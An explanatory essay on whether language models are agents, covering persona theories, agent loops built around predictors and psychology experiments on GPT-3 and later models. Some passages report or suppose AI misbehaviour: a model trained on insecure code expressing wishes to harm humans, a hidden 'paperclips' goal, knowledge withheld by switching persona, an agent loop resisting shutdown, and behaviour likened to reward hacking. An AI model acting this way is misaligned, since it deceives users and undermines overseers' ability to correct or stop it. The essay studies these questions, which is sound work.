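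Marks and colleagues develop this idea into a theory that makes predictions. In their theory, a model learns many characters during its training on text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This implies that each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. The theory would explain why a model that researchers trained to write insecure code in answer to simple requests began to express a wish to harm humans or take over the world. Someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely than most people to be malicious. When the researchers changed the requests to ask explicitly for insecure code, training on the same replies no longer had this effect, presumably because supplying what someone asked for is not a sign of malice.

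The theory also suggests where some of an assistant's apparent goals come from. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". They consider it extremely implausible that anything in its later training encouraged this. But making paperclips is a stock example of a dangerous goal in writing about AI, so the model's training text would have included it.

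Studies of activity inside the networks provide similar evidence. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* identified patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that such patterns form early in training on text, and that patterns taken from that stage still control the same traits in the finished chat model.

Some evidence doesn't fit the picture of a single well-defined character. In April 2026, nostalgebraist's *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)* described a growing impression that assistants' personalities were becoming less coherent even as the models became more capable. A test by Marks and colleagues raises a more precise difficulty. They wrote a user's message that promised one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant a dice problem, a kind of task Claude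 Sonnet 4.5 prefers, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's message. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variations, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about half.

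The user was speaking, not the Assistant, and a pure predictor should treat a fair coin as fair. The later training had therefore changed more than the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues see several possible explanations, including that the network acquired preferences of its own, that the Assistant's traits affect everything the network writes, or that the network learned to expect events to go the way the Assistant would like. They do not think the evidence settles which is right.

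They also describe how a system could pursue a goal that none of its characters has. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about nothing after 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case neither character would lie, because Bob wouldn't know the answer and Alice would never be asked, but users still wouldn't get the answer.

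## The view that a predictor becomes an agent when placed in a loop

In the example of Alice and Bob, a system pursues a goal that neither of its characters has. A program built around a language model could do the same with an explicit goal that someone has typed in. People who hold this view build on Chalmers's idea of GPT-3 as an engine for agents. They can accept Sutton's claim that the model has no goals, because they attribute the goal to the whole system.

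Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, drew a similar line between model and system when he discussed belief. He thinks the bare model cannot have beliefs because it only computes which words are likely to come next. He accepts that it makes sense to ask whether the system around the model has beliefs, but he thinks a simple question-answering program has none because it cannot check its words against the world. Shanahan's *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) adds that people need less caution about the word "belief" as developers build more capabilities around the model.

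The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* that pure language models such as GPT-3 have no consistent goals and behave like a stable agent only while the prompt stays stable. But such a model could serve as a component of an agent, much as talking to oneself helps a person. A child whose goal is to tie shoelaces may recite a rhyme about rabbit ears, which has no goal of its own but helps the child remember the steps and stay on the task.

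### Gao's loop

In *Building AGI Using Language Models* (August 2020), the AI researcher Leo Gao described how such a system might work. Gao accepted that GPT-3 could not follow goals, but argued that a model good enough at predicting text could also predict what would happen next in almost any situation, so one could ask it which action would best achieve a goal. Gao expected poor answers because the model could not consider every possible consequence in a single reply, so the design breaks the question into smaller ones.

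Suppose it is noon and someone wants a birthday cake in the office by three. One turn of the loop would go as follows.

| Step | For the cake | Prediction or selection |
|---|---|---|
| State the goal | "Have a cake for ten people in the office by 3 p.m." | Neither: a person writes it |
| List possible actions | The model continues a list of things one could do: order from the bakery, buy from the supermarket, bake one | Prediction |
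| Predict each result | The model continues "I order from the bakery at noon. By 3 p.m." | Prediction |
| Score each result | The model answers whether a cake for ten is now in the office | Prediction |
| Choose the best action | The program compares the scores and takes the highest | Selection |
| Break it into smaller steps | The model turns "buy from the supermarket" into checking the stock, paying and booking a courier | Prediction |
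| Act and repeat | The model writes a command to check the stock. The program runs it, adds the reply to its description of the situation and starts again | Prediction, then ordinary software |

One imagined future per action would be unreliable, so Gao proposed Monte Carlo tree search, a method that follows many possible sequences of actions and averages their results. Suppose the cake arrives on time in 4 of 10 imagined futures for the bakery, 8 of 10 for the supermarket and 1 of 10 for baking. The program picks the supermarket. If the supermarket's website then shows that it has sold out, the program adds this to the situation and runs the loop again. The cake now arrives on time in none of the supermarket's 10 futures, 3 of the bakery's because time has passed, and 7 for a café downstairs that is new to the list, so the program picks the café.

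The system kept to its target after an obstacle, although the model only continued text and the program only compared numbers. It also fits Kenton and colleagues' criterion well, because it would choose differently if it had information that its actions had different effects. Butlin would probably still not call it an agent, since no part of it learned from the results of its outputs.

Gao called the design a thought experiment, because GPT-3 was not good enough at predicting events. Three years later, *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) tested something close to it with LLaMA-33B, a base model. The task was to rearrange up to five blocks into given stacks. Given four solved examples and asked for a plan, the model solved 17% of the problems that needed two moves, 2% of those that needed four and none of those that needed six. With a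 search program around the same model, the figures were 100%, 88% and 42%. More attempts alone did not explain the gain. Without the search program, the model solved only 23%, 7% and none, even when it wrote ten plans for each problem and needed only one to succeed.

This is good evidence that a loop can produce plans using a model that plans badly when asked directly. However, the program gave the model more help than Gao's would. It listed the legal moves at each point, which nobody can do for the goal of getting a cake, and it used ordinary code to count how many of the goal's conditions a predicted arrangement met.

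### Wanting, judged from outside

Whether the cake system wants a cake depends partly on how we use the word "wants". In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Nate Soares (2023) proposes a definition based only on behaviour. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles. In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky, nobody would ordinarily say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to talk about its goals, whatever was going on inside it.

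Describing the cake system this way is useful because someone who knows its target can predict, without knowing anything about tokens, that it will try another shop if the first one sells out.

When people said that language models had turned out not to want much, Soares replied that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and that these were more or less the same fact. Long tasks go wrong in ways nobody can list in advance, so a system that completes them has to keep finding new ways to reach the same goal. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* offers some evidence for this link. It reports a correlation of 0.95 between agents' scores on a simple test of adaptability and their scores on SWE-bench, a set of software problems, though the correlation might also arise because stronger models do better at most things.

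Soares also claims, with less argument, that the system's target need not be the one people trained it on. Just as squirrels want nuts, humans want things that once helped them leave descendants, but humans have since invented birth control. He warns that a system good at getting past obstacles would treat people who try to shut it down as another obstacle.

In the comments on Soares's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that this warning relies on a different meaning of "want" from the usual arguments about dangerous AI, which concern wants that people cannot control. If a system merely finds good strategies for whatever its prompt specifies, people can change what it wants by changing the prompt. Another commenter suggested that whether the model counts as an agent depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A calculator is a tool even if it is part of a larger system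 with a goal, and a model inside a loop may be a tool too.

Christiano seems right that wanting in Soares's sense does not imply resistance to being switched off. A third commenter noted that a chess program finds a way to win against almost any moves, but does nothing if someone flips the board. The cake system would likewise ignore a person about to close it if its predictions covered only shops and couriers. But if the model predicted that closing the program at one o'clock would mean no cake, actions that kept it open would score higher, and the program might select one. This could happen even though the model wanted nothing and the person could have changed the goal a minute earlier.

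### When the best answer is an agent

In Gao's design, a person builds the loop. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) argues that a model without wants might write one itself. In the post's story, a highly capable model is tuned to give helpful answers and has no memory between requests and no aims of its own. A user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model names two online shops. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short script that requests ideas from the model, requests code to carry out each one, and runs the code. This loop is cruder than Gao's because it tries every idea without comparing predicted results.

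According to the post, the model does not need to care about paperclips to write this script. It only has to recognise that language models can turn ideas into programs, and that a program that keeps trying things is an effective way to get something done. The danger comes from how good the answers are, since a good answer can involve using an agent. Forbidding the model to call itself would not help much, because it could recommend calling another model.

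One commenter objected that the post separates planning from acting too sharply, since anyone carrying out a plan has to keep thinking. The reply was that the story's actions also come one at a time, and that working out a good next action is still different from being the agent that carries it out. Gao's loop supports this reply, because the model suggests each action based on earlier results and the program carries it out.

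The argument is weaker when applied to GPT-3. Its training favoured likely text, and the likely answer to a question about paperclips is the name of a shop. To favour effective answers over merely likely ones, it needs something more, such as further training, a carefully written prompt or a program that scores results. The user in the story also reads the script and decides not to run it. However, a commenter predicted that someone would build a tool to run such code at the press of a button, and coding agents now routinely run commands their models write.

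### Finding the goal

If the goal belongs to the whole system, we should be able to say which part contains it. In the system Hao and colleagues built, the goal was a list of conditions, such as the orange block being on the red one. If someone replaced the list, the same model would help build different stacks.

It is less clear where the goal is in Gao's design, because it lies partly in the program and partly in how GPT-3 interprets the sentence describing it. The program can put the sentence about the cake into every prompt, so that it never drops out of GPT-3's context window. But the model's answers determine whether a tray of cupcakes counts as a cake for ten, and if those answers vary, so does the target. Gao also has the model summarise past events to save space, and a summary could leave out that one guest cannot eat nuts.

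### How far the predictions hold

The loop also depends on the model judging results well. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) compared tree search with a simpler method on database queries and school maths problems. In the simpler method, a model writes several complete answers and the program takes the one with the highest score. The study used the correct answers to simulate judges of different accuracy. In this study, tree search did clearly better only if the judge was at least about 90% accurate, and it did worse at 80% or below. GPT-4 Turbo chose the correct answer over a wrong one 94% of the time in maths, but only about 76% of the time for database queries.

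Errors also build up when the program looks several steps ahead. In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024), GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 59.9% of the changes that actions caused in text games. If errors are independent, the chance of getting ten such predictions right in a row is

0.599¹⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or less than 1%. Later work improved on this by training models specifically to predict results. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, trained a small base model on records of an agent acting in text environments. It then predicted the exact next result 98.6% of the time in a simulated science lab, which by the same rough arithmetic gives an 87% chance of ten correct predictions in a row. In a simulated online shop, where a search can return almost anything, it managed 79%, or about a 10% chance over ten steps.

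Gao's loop limits the harm from wrong guesses because it receives a real result after every action. A wrong guess about the bakery matters little if the bakery's reply corrects it a minute later. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o shop entirely within the model's predictions, then repeated its actions in the real shop. The repeated actions succeeded only 56% as often as when GPT-4o used the shop directly, but starting from real search results raised this ratio to nearly 100%.

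Some actions, such as paying for a cake that will arrive at five, can't be undone once the agent sees their real results. Li and colleagues therefore had agents check the predicted result before paying. All seven agents succeeded more often, though further checks did not always help. GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33% with up to two checks per attempt, but was only 26% with up to fifty. The researchers think this happened because repeated checks change the text the agent works from, and therefore how it behaves.

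### Better predictions, better choices

On this view, a better predictor should make a better agent even if nothing else changes. Suppose the model's estimate of each action's chance of success is off by at most e, and the program picks the action with the highest estimate. The model may overestimate that action by up to e and underestimate the best action by up to e, so the chosen action's true chance of success is at most 2e lower than the best action's. If e is 0.1, the difference is at most 0.2. Halving the model's error halves this limit.

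Gao expected better text prediction to reduce these errors. A model first improves by learning spelling and grammar, and once it has mastered them, it can improve mainly by learning how events follow from one another. This is plausible as a long-run trend, but a more capable model does not always predict results better. In a simulated household that Li and colleagues used, GPT-5 predicted 35% of results exactly when given no examples, while the much weaker GPT-4o mini predicted 45%. With three examples in the prompt, GPT-5 was slightly ahead, at 67% to 64%. Some of the errors may have been differences in wording, which need not affect an agent's choices. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) therefore proposes judging a predictor by whether an agent makes the same decisions with it as in the real environment.

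The argument also depends on a program that compares predicted results, which many current agents lack. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict the results of actions, describes many agents as largely reactive, going straight from the latest observation to the next action. The surrounding program then carries out whatever the model writes, so any fitting of actions to the goal has to happen inside the model. A base model that predicts better may not make a better agent, because it would also imitate an incompetent party planner more accurately.

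## Does GPT-3 fit its choices to the situation described to it?

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2023) treated GPT-3 as a participant in psychology experiments to test how well it fits its choices to a situation. They gave it twelve well-known puzzles and then four kinds of longer task. A program generated the prompts for the longer tasks, so they are unlikely to have appeared in the training text. Binz and Schulz set GPT-3 to pick the most likely token every time, except where they needed probabilities.

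### Twelve puzzles and their rewordings

GPT-3 got six of the puzzles right, and its six mistakes were ones that people commonly make. One that it got right concerns a hit-and-run accident in a city where 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time reports a blue cab. The probability that the cab really was blue is

(0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) ≈ 0.41.

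People often overestimate the probability that the cab was blue because they overlook how rare blue cabs are, but GPT-3 answered 0.4. When Binz and Schulz then asked for the probability that the cab was black, GPT-3 answered 0.2, although all the cabs in the problem were green or blue.

In another puzzle, the solver sees four cards, A, K, 4 and 7, and must choose which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people pick A and 4. GPT-3 gave the right answer, A and 7. When Binz and Schulz listed the same cards in the order 4, 7, A and K, it picked A and K.

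These puzzles come from famous experiments, so GPT-3's training text may well have included the answers. Its answers to the reworded versions suggest that it relied on the familiar wording at least some of the time. That fits the view that GPT-3 only continues text. It fits less well with the idea that the model was imitating a person thinking about the problem, since few people would give a black cab a one-in-five chance.

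One puzzle comes closer to testing whether GPT-3 adapts to a situation. A boy called Toma is often late for school, and the model has to choose the better question for finding out why he is late again. In one version, he couldn't find something, such as his shoes or his books, on three of six days, and his bicycle had broken on two. GPT-3 chose to ask whether he couldn't find something. In the other version, his bicycle had broken on five of eight days, and GPT-3 chose to ask about the bicycle. The choice changed in the right direction, but a model could also do this by picking the option that repeats the most frequent phrase in the prompt.

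### Thirteen thousand gambles

In the first of the longer tasks, GPT-3 chose between two gambles. A prompt of this kind in the supplement to the preprint *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) begins with the question "Which option do you prefer?" The next lines offer option F, an "80% chance of 4,000 dollars (20% chance of 0 dollars)", and option J, a "100% guarantee of 3,000 dollars". The last line reads "A: Option", and the model's next token, F or J, is its choice.

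Here F is worth 0.8 × 4,000 = 3,200 dollars on average, so choosing J costs 200 dollars in expected winnings. Psychologists call this loss "regret". Across more than 13,000 problems, the largest GPT-3 model's regret was lower than that of random choice but higher than people's. The three smaller models did no better than chance. Binz and Schulz also tried twelve different wordings on 2,500 of the gambles, and the largest model beat chance with ten of them. The other two wordings both used an instruction to "select" an option instead of a question.

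This is modest evidence of a target, since the choices tend towards more money and the result mostly holds under rewording. But GPT-3 also showed three of the six biases that the researchers looked for, including one that someone interested only in money would not have. Suppose one player receives 1,000 dollars and can then take another 500 for certain or an even chance of another 1,000. A second player receives 2,000 dollars and has to choose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both are choosing between a certain 1,500 and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. People tend to gamble more in the second case, and so did GPT-3. We would expect this kind of error if GPT-3 imitates human writers, but imitation does not explain why it didn't show the other three biases.

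### Learning from payouts

The next task gave no odds, so GPT-3 had to learn from results. Two slot machines paid varying amounts. GPT-3 first saw four payouts that the experimenters had arranged, then had either one or six free choices. After each choice, the program added the payout to the prompt and prompted GPT-3 again, a very simple version of the loop Gao described.

Suppose machine F has paid 52, 55 and 49 dollars, and machine J has paid 47 dollars once. F is the better choice if the player has one turn left, but with six turns left it may be worth trying J again, because the player can keep using J if it proves better. Choosing the less familiar option for this reason is called directed exploration, and people do more of it when they have more turns left.

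In 3,200 of these games, GPT-3 had an average regret of 2.72, compared with 3.24 for people. It could not have done this from memory, because the payouts in the prompt were the only guide to which machine was better. Its weights stayed the same throughout, but the payouts changed its choices. This goes against Sutton's claim that a language model does not adjust to what happens, unless only a change in the weights counts as adjusting.

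However, Binz and Schulz found that GPT-3, unlike people, did not choose the less familiar machine more often in longer games, when it had six choices left. GPT-3 also showed no increase in random exploration, in which a player makes noisier choices when there is time to benefit from what they reveal. This second result is weaker evidence, because the software always took the most likely token and so added no randomness of its own.

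GPT-3's low regret therefore does not show that it planned ahead. It made a better first choice than people did in the longer games, but people improved more as they played and caught up by the end. With two machines, four free observations and at most six turns, a player can do well by always choosing whichever machine looks better so far. Binz and Schulz (2022) also reported in the preprint that GPT-3 favoured the machine it had seen more often, even without a good reason. They attributed this partly to its training on text, where a phrase that has just appeared is likely to appear again.

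Butlin's account fits this result well. GPT-3's training never rewarded an output for improving later inputs, and in the game GPT-3 failed to choose options in order to gain information for later turns. The result fits less well with a simple version of the imitation view, since human players do explore. But the training text probably contained few turn-by-turn records of people playing such games, so the model may have had little to imitate.

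### Planning and repeating

The two-step task tests whether a player considers how its actions lead to results. In each round, the player chooses to fly to planet X or planet Y. The spaceship reaches the chosen planet 70% of the time and the other planet 30% of the time. The player then trades with one of two aliens there and receives either treasure or junk. Each alien's chance of giving treasure changes slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

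Suppose the player takes the ship to X, lands on Y by accident and finds treasure. Someone who simply repeats rewarded actions will take the ship to X again. Someone who plans will notice that the treasure was on Y. If the chance of treasure now seems to be 0.7 on Y and 0.4 on X, the ship to Y finds treasure with probability

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.61,

and the ship to X with probability

0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49.

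So the planner switches ships after a success. The two strategies give different answers only when the ship has gone to the wrong planet.

| After taking the ship to X | Repeating what was rewarded | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on X, found treasure | Ship to X | Ship to X |
| Landed on X, found junk | Ship to Y | Ship to Y |
| Landed on Y, found treasure | Ship to X | Ship to Y |
| Landed on Y, found junk | Ship to Y | Ship to X |

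Binz and Schulz ran 200 games of 20 rounds each. After an accidental landing, GPT-3 became less likely to repeat its choice of ship if it had found treasure, and more likely if it had found junk. This is the planner's pattern, whereas people usually show a mixture of the two. They then changed the story to one about a musician who travels between mountains on a magic carpet. The effect after a lucky accident remained, but the effect after an unlucky one was no longer statistically significant.

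If GPT-3 was planning, this result is the study's strongest evidence that prediction can produce goal pursuit. But GPT-3 could produce the same pattern with a simpler rule, by naming whichever planet the prompt last linked with treasure and avoiding one it linked with junk. The rule works because each ship is named after the planet it usually reaches. To distinguish planning from this rule, an experimenter could say that the ships' controls are now crossed, so that the ship marked X usually lands on Y. A planner would then board the ship marked X to reach treasure on Y, much as the mouse on very slippery ice should set off left to slide right.

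### When an action causes something

The last task did vary the effects of actions. GPT-3 received records of 20 wine casks, showing whether each contained substances A, B and C. One version of the prompt added that A tends to produce both B and C, while the other said that B tends to produce A, which tends to produce C. The model then had to estimate how many of 20 new casks would contain C if someone had added B by hand, or if B had been found in them.

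In the first version, finding B in a cask is a sign that A is probably there too, so C becomes more likely. Adding B by hand gives no evidence about A, so it should not change the estimate for C. In the second version, adding B sets off the chain and makes C more likely, just as finding B does. Someone who wants casks containing C therefore has a reason to add B only in the second version.

GPT-3's answers in the first version were partly right. It raised its estimate for C when B was found and gave the correct estimate when someone had added B, but it did not lower its estimate when B was absent. In the second version, the prompt described a different mechanism, but GPT-3 made exactly the same predictions. Binz and Schulz concluded that its earlier successes were probably accidental.

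This task comes closest to Kenton and colleagues' criterion, which is whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. GPT-3 was only making predictions here, but anyone who used them to choose an action would have made the same choice in both versions. This supports the view that GPT-3 lacks something an agent needs. It is also a problem for the view that a loop can turn a predictor into an agent, because Gao's loop relies on the model to predict each action's effects before any real feedback arrives.

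GPT-3 may also have failed because it lacked the ability to combine 20 records with a statement about causes. It handled easier causal questions, such as which flowers to remove from a bouquet to stop someone sneezing. Binz and Schulz think it is hard, perhaps impossible, to learn about interventions by passively receiving text, and they recommend letting models interact with the world.

### Which "Davinci" took the tests

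Binz and Schulz name their main model only as "Davinci", the largest of four that OpenAI offered. That could mean the base model davinci or an instruction-tuned model with the same word in its name, since both kinds were available when they posted the preprint in June 2022. *Instruction Induction* (May 2022) tested how well models could work out an instruction from a few examples. The base davinci reached 9.8% of human performance, and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 reached 65.7%.

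The tidy one-sentence answers to the puzzles look more like those of a tuned model. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) found that davinci had trouble understanding instructions when the prompt included no examples, but this evidence is only circumstantial.

If the model was text-davinci-002, its successes do not show that training on text prediction alone was enough to produce them. Its failures would not show how davinci would do on the same tasks, although there is little reason to expect davinci to do better. The results would still matter for the argument with Sutton and Butlin, because OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by imitation, not reinforcement learning. The model would have played the slot machines well without ever having learned from the results of its own moves.

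Experiments on later base models help fill the gap, though their results seem at first to disagree. In *Turning large language models into cognitive models*, Binz and Schulz (2023) gave a similar slot-machine task to LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta. Its regret was 7.21, against 2.33 for people, and it showed neither kind of exploration. But they sampled its choices with the amount of randomness set to fit human choices as closely as possible. Because the model predicted human choices barely better than chance, this may have made its play nearly random.

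*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) always used the model's most likely answer, as the GPT-3 study did. Six of the seven models it highlighted, including the base model LLaMA-2-70, beat people on the slot machines; the exception was Google's text-bison. Most of the models still explored little. LLaMA-2-70 also scored about as well across the tasks as Meta's chat-tuned version, though the two differed greatly in how many risks they took. So a base model can learn from payouts in its prompt, but this does not prove that davinci could.

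Binz and Schulz also trained a new output layer for LLaMA 65B on people's choices, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Regret fell to 2.38, and both kinds of exploration appeared. The base model therefore already encoded the information needed to explore as people do, such as how often it had seen each machine and how many turns remained, but it did not use this information when it simply continued the text.

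### Longer games

Six turns are too few for a lack of exploration to hurt a player much. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested chat-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on longer games. Their harder game had five buttons. The best button gave a reward 60% of the time, and each of the others did so 40% of the time.

A player who never explores can easily get stuck here. Suppose someone tries each button once and from then on always presses the one with the highest average payout. The best button fails on its first try with probability 0.4. The probability that at least one of the other four pays out is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 0.87. If both things happen, the best button has an average of zero, while another has an average that can never fall to zero again. The player will never return to the best button, and the probability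 of this is about

0.4 × 0.87 ≈ 0.35.

GPT-4 often got stuck in a similar way. Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave it a plain description of the game and a list of past results, and had it play 20 games of 500 rounds. In more than 60% of the games, it pressed the best button only a few times and then never again. In other set-ups, it instead pressed all the buttons about equally often and never settled on the better ones.

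Only one combination of model and prompt explored well. GPT-4 succeeded when the prompt included a hint to explore, an instruction to reason in words first, and each button's average payout instead of the full list of past payouts. Without the averages, the same set-up failed. This supports the view that the agent is the whole system, because ordinary software had to calculate the averages. Krishnamurthy and colleagues doubt that such summaries would be as easy to write for more complicated problems, and suggest that models may need further training instead.

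### When the model picks the goal

The experimenters decided what counted as success in all these tasks, but in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, March 2026), players chose their own goals. The players were 175 people and five models, and the task was an alchemy game with six potions, each made from two or four ingredients in the right order. After a short practice, players chose a potion and tried a recipe for it in each of 144 turns. They then took a surprise test on all six recipes.

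People moved between potions and gradually learned several recipes, while GPT-5 usually found one recipe and kept using it. People chose the same potion twice in a row 54% of the time, whereas GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B did so about 93% of the time. GPT-5 made its chosen potion in 87% of attempts, compared with 40% for people, but in the surprise test it got only 22% of the answers right, while people got 64%. Qwen3 showed a similar drop.

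The other two models behaved differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated potions about as often as people did and scored 99% on the test. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, switched potions more often than people did but learned few recipes.

Molinaro and colleagues compare GPT-5's behaviour to reward hacking, which means earning good feedback in a way that defeats the feedback's purpose. That seems a little harsh, since nobody had told the players to learn every recipe. If the goal was to make potions, GPT-5 pursued it very well. Claude failed more clearly. It usually kept choosing the first potion on the list and succeeded in only 7% of attempts, even though a two-ingredient potion has 12 possible recipes and a four-ingredient one has 24. It did not find a new way to its chosen goal after an obstacle. Claude's success rate rose to 45% when Molinaro and colleagues presented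 the same game as learning acrobatic moves, so its behaviour depended partly on the story, as GPT-3's answers had.

The study also offers some evidence against the imitation view, at least for tuned models. When the prompt told GPT-5 to act like one of the student participants, it still repeated its choice 95% of the time. If the model could readily imitate a student, this instruction should have made its choices more like the students' choices. Reasoning in words before each choice made Qwen3 switch more often but did not make GPT-5 less repetitive.

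A second game in the same study tests goal pursuit more fairly because it had a definite target. Players had to fill as many fishing nets as possible, each with one kind of animal. The number of crabs, fish or octopuses on offer kept changing, and switching to another animal meant losing the net's contents. People tend to stick with their first choice for too long. GPT-5 did this even more than people, but still filled 36.7 nets on average, against 38.6 for people. Gemini filled 39.0, although its training data may have included the published results of the original experiment. Claude switched animals in only 10 of its 40 games, and only once in each of those 10, however good the other offers became.

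## What a prompt can ask of a base model, and what instruction tuning changed

Small changes in wording often changed GPT-3's results in these experiments. For example, its answer to a logic puzzle changed when the same four cards were put in a different order. This is partly because a base model has no separate place for requests. Someone who wants it to do a task has to write the beginning of a document in which the completed task would plausibly come next. If something else is more likely to come next, GPT-3 will usually write that instead, even if it could have done the task.

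### Asking by example

Brown and colleagues got their best results from GPT-3 with few-shot prompts, which contain several worked examples of a task followed by a new case with the answer missing. They typically used between 10 and 100 examples, about as many as would fit in the prompt. They compared these with prompts that had one example (one-shot) or none (zero-shot).

One of their prompts gets GPT-3 to correct English grammar. Each example has two lines, the first starting with "Poor English input:" and the second with "Good English output:". Here are two of the examples and one of GPT-3's answers.

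| After "Poor English input:" | After "Good English output:" | Who wrote the output |
|---|---|---|
| I eated the purple berries. | I ate the purple berries. | A person |
| Thank you for picking me as your designer. I'd appreciate it. | Thank you for choosing me as your designer. I appreciate it. | A person |
| Mary arranged for, in St. Louis, John to rent a house cheap. | Mary arranged for John to rent a house in St. Louis. | GPT-3 |

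The prompt stops after the last "Good English output:", and GPT-3 continues from there. To correct another sentence, the user adds it at the bottom in the same format. GPT-3's sentence about Mary is grammatical, but it leaves out the word "cheap", so John's rent could be high. The prompt contains no instruction to keep the meaning, and the examples don't make this clear either. In the second one, a person changed "picking" to "choosing", although "picking" was not a mistake.

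Examples can also show what form an answer should take. In a test called LAMBADA, a model has to predict the last word of a passage, but a language model can't tell that the next word is the last. After "Alice went to visit her friend", it might reasonably predict "in", as in "in the hospital", which LAMBADA would count as wrong. Brown and colleagues therefore turned the passages into fill-in-the-blank questions and put solved ones at the start of the prompt.

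Suppose, as before, that GPT-3 gives "Bob" a probability of 0.70, "in" 0.08 and a comma 0.06. Once the examples have shown that a single word must complete the sentence, it can rule out "in" and the comma. If the other probabilities keep their proportions, the probability of "Bob" rises to

0.70 / (1 − 0.08 − 0.06) ≈ 0.81.

GPT-3 is now more likely to be right, although it has learned nothing about Alice's friends.

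In the real test, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% with no examples to 86.4% with several. With only one example it was 72.5%, perhaps because models need several to recognise the pattern. The new format made the smallest model in the GPT-3 family almost 20% worse, so small models seem to lack the ability to use examples.

### Teaching a task or pointing to it

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a task from the examples in its prompt or recognises one it learned in training. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on what GPT-3's results imply, argues that the model learns new tasks as it reads. According to the essay, a network could memorise thousands of sums, but GPT-3's training text contains so many that a rule for addition eventually takes up less room than a list of answers. The text also contains many slightly different tasks, and at some point a general method for picking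 up a task from its context becomes simpler than a separate method for each. Training on prediction would then have produced a system that can learn from a prompt without anyone having designed it to.

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argue that examples mostly help GPT-3 find the right task among those it already knows. They had GPT-3 models translate French into English and scored the results with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches the wording of a human one. These are the scores for a model with about 13 billion weights:

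| Style of prompt | No examples | One example | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original format | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| Only the labels "French:" and "English:" | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |

With no examples, the simple labels scored higher than the original format did with ten. Adding ten examples to the labels raised the score by only 0.1. A third prompt, also without examples, described a masterful translator who translates the sentence flawlessly, and it scored 32.9. These prompts changed the model's score without teaching it any French.

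Adding a single example made the simple prompt perform worse. Reynolds and McDonell read the output and found that the model treated the example as if it were connected to the new sentence, like an earlier line of the same story.

The blogger nostalgebraist, writing as nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, describes follow-up tests by janus. When the model failed to translate a sentence from a prompt without examples, it often made no attempt and wrote a blank line or another French phrase instead. An average score hides this. As a rough illustration, suppose that a real attempt earns 33 points and anything else earns none. A model that attempts 57% of the sentences then averages about 19, which is what the original format scored with no examples. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that the model's French was poor, when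 it had often not treated the text as a request for a translation.

As nost points out, nobody could learn French from a hundred pairs of sentences. On the WebQuestions trivia set, GPT-3 got 14.4% right with no examples and 41.5% with many. The examples were other questions with their answers, so they could hardly have supplied the missing facts either. GPT-3 must already have known most of those facts, and the examples probably showed it what sort of answer to give.

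The translation results are less conclusive than they look. Reynolds and McDonell tested only one pair of languages and had to infer the sizes of the models they used. They also could not rerun OpenAI's test with 64 examples, for which OpenAI had reported a score of 38.3, higher than any of theirs. Examples may therefore do more than identify the task. For instance, they might show how literal a translation should be, which would help on a measure based on matching a particular wording.

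In other cases, GPT-3 clearly takes something new from the prompt. Brown and colleagues gave it a prompt that defined "farduddle" as jumping up and down really fast, and it wrote a sentence about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and started doing "crazy farduddles". It could not have learned the word in training, or which slot machine was paying better in Binz and Schulz's games. Brown and colleagues think tasks lie on a spectrum, with translation near one end and unscrambling words or using invented ones near the other.

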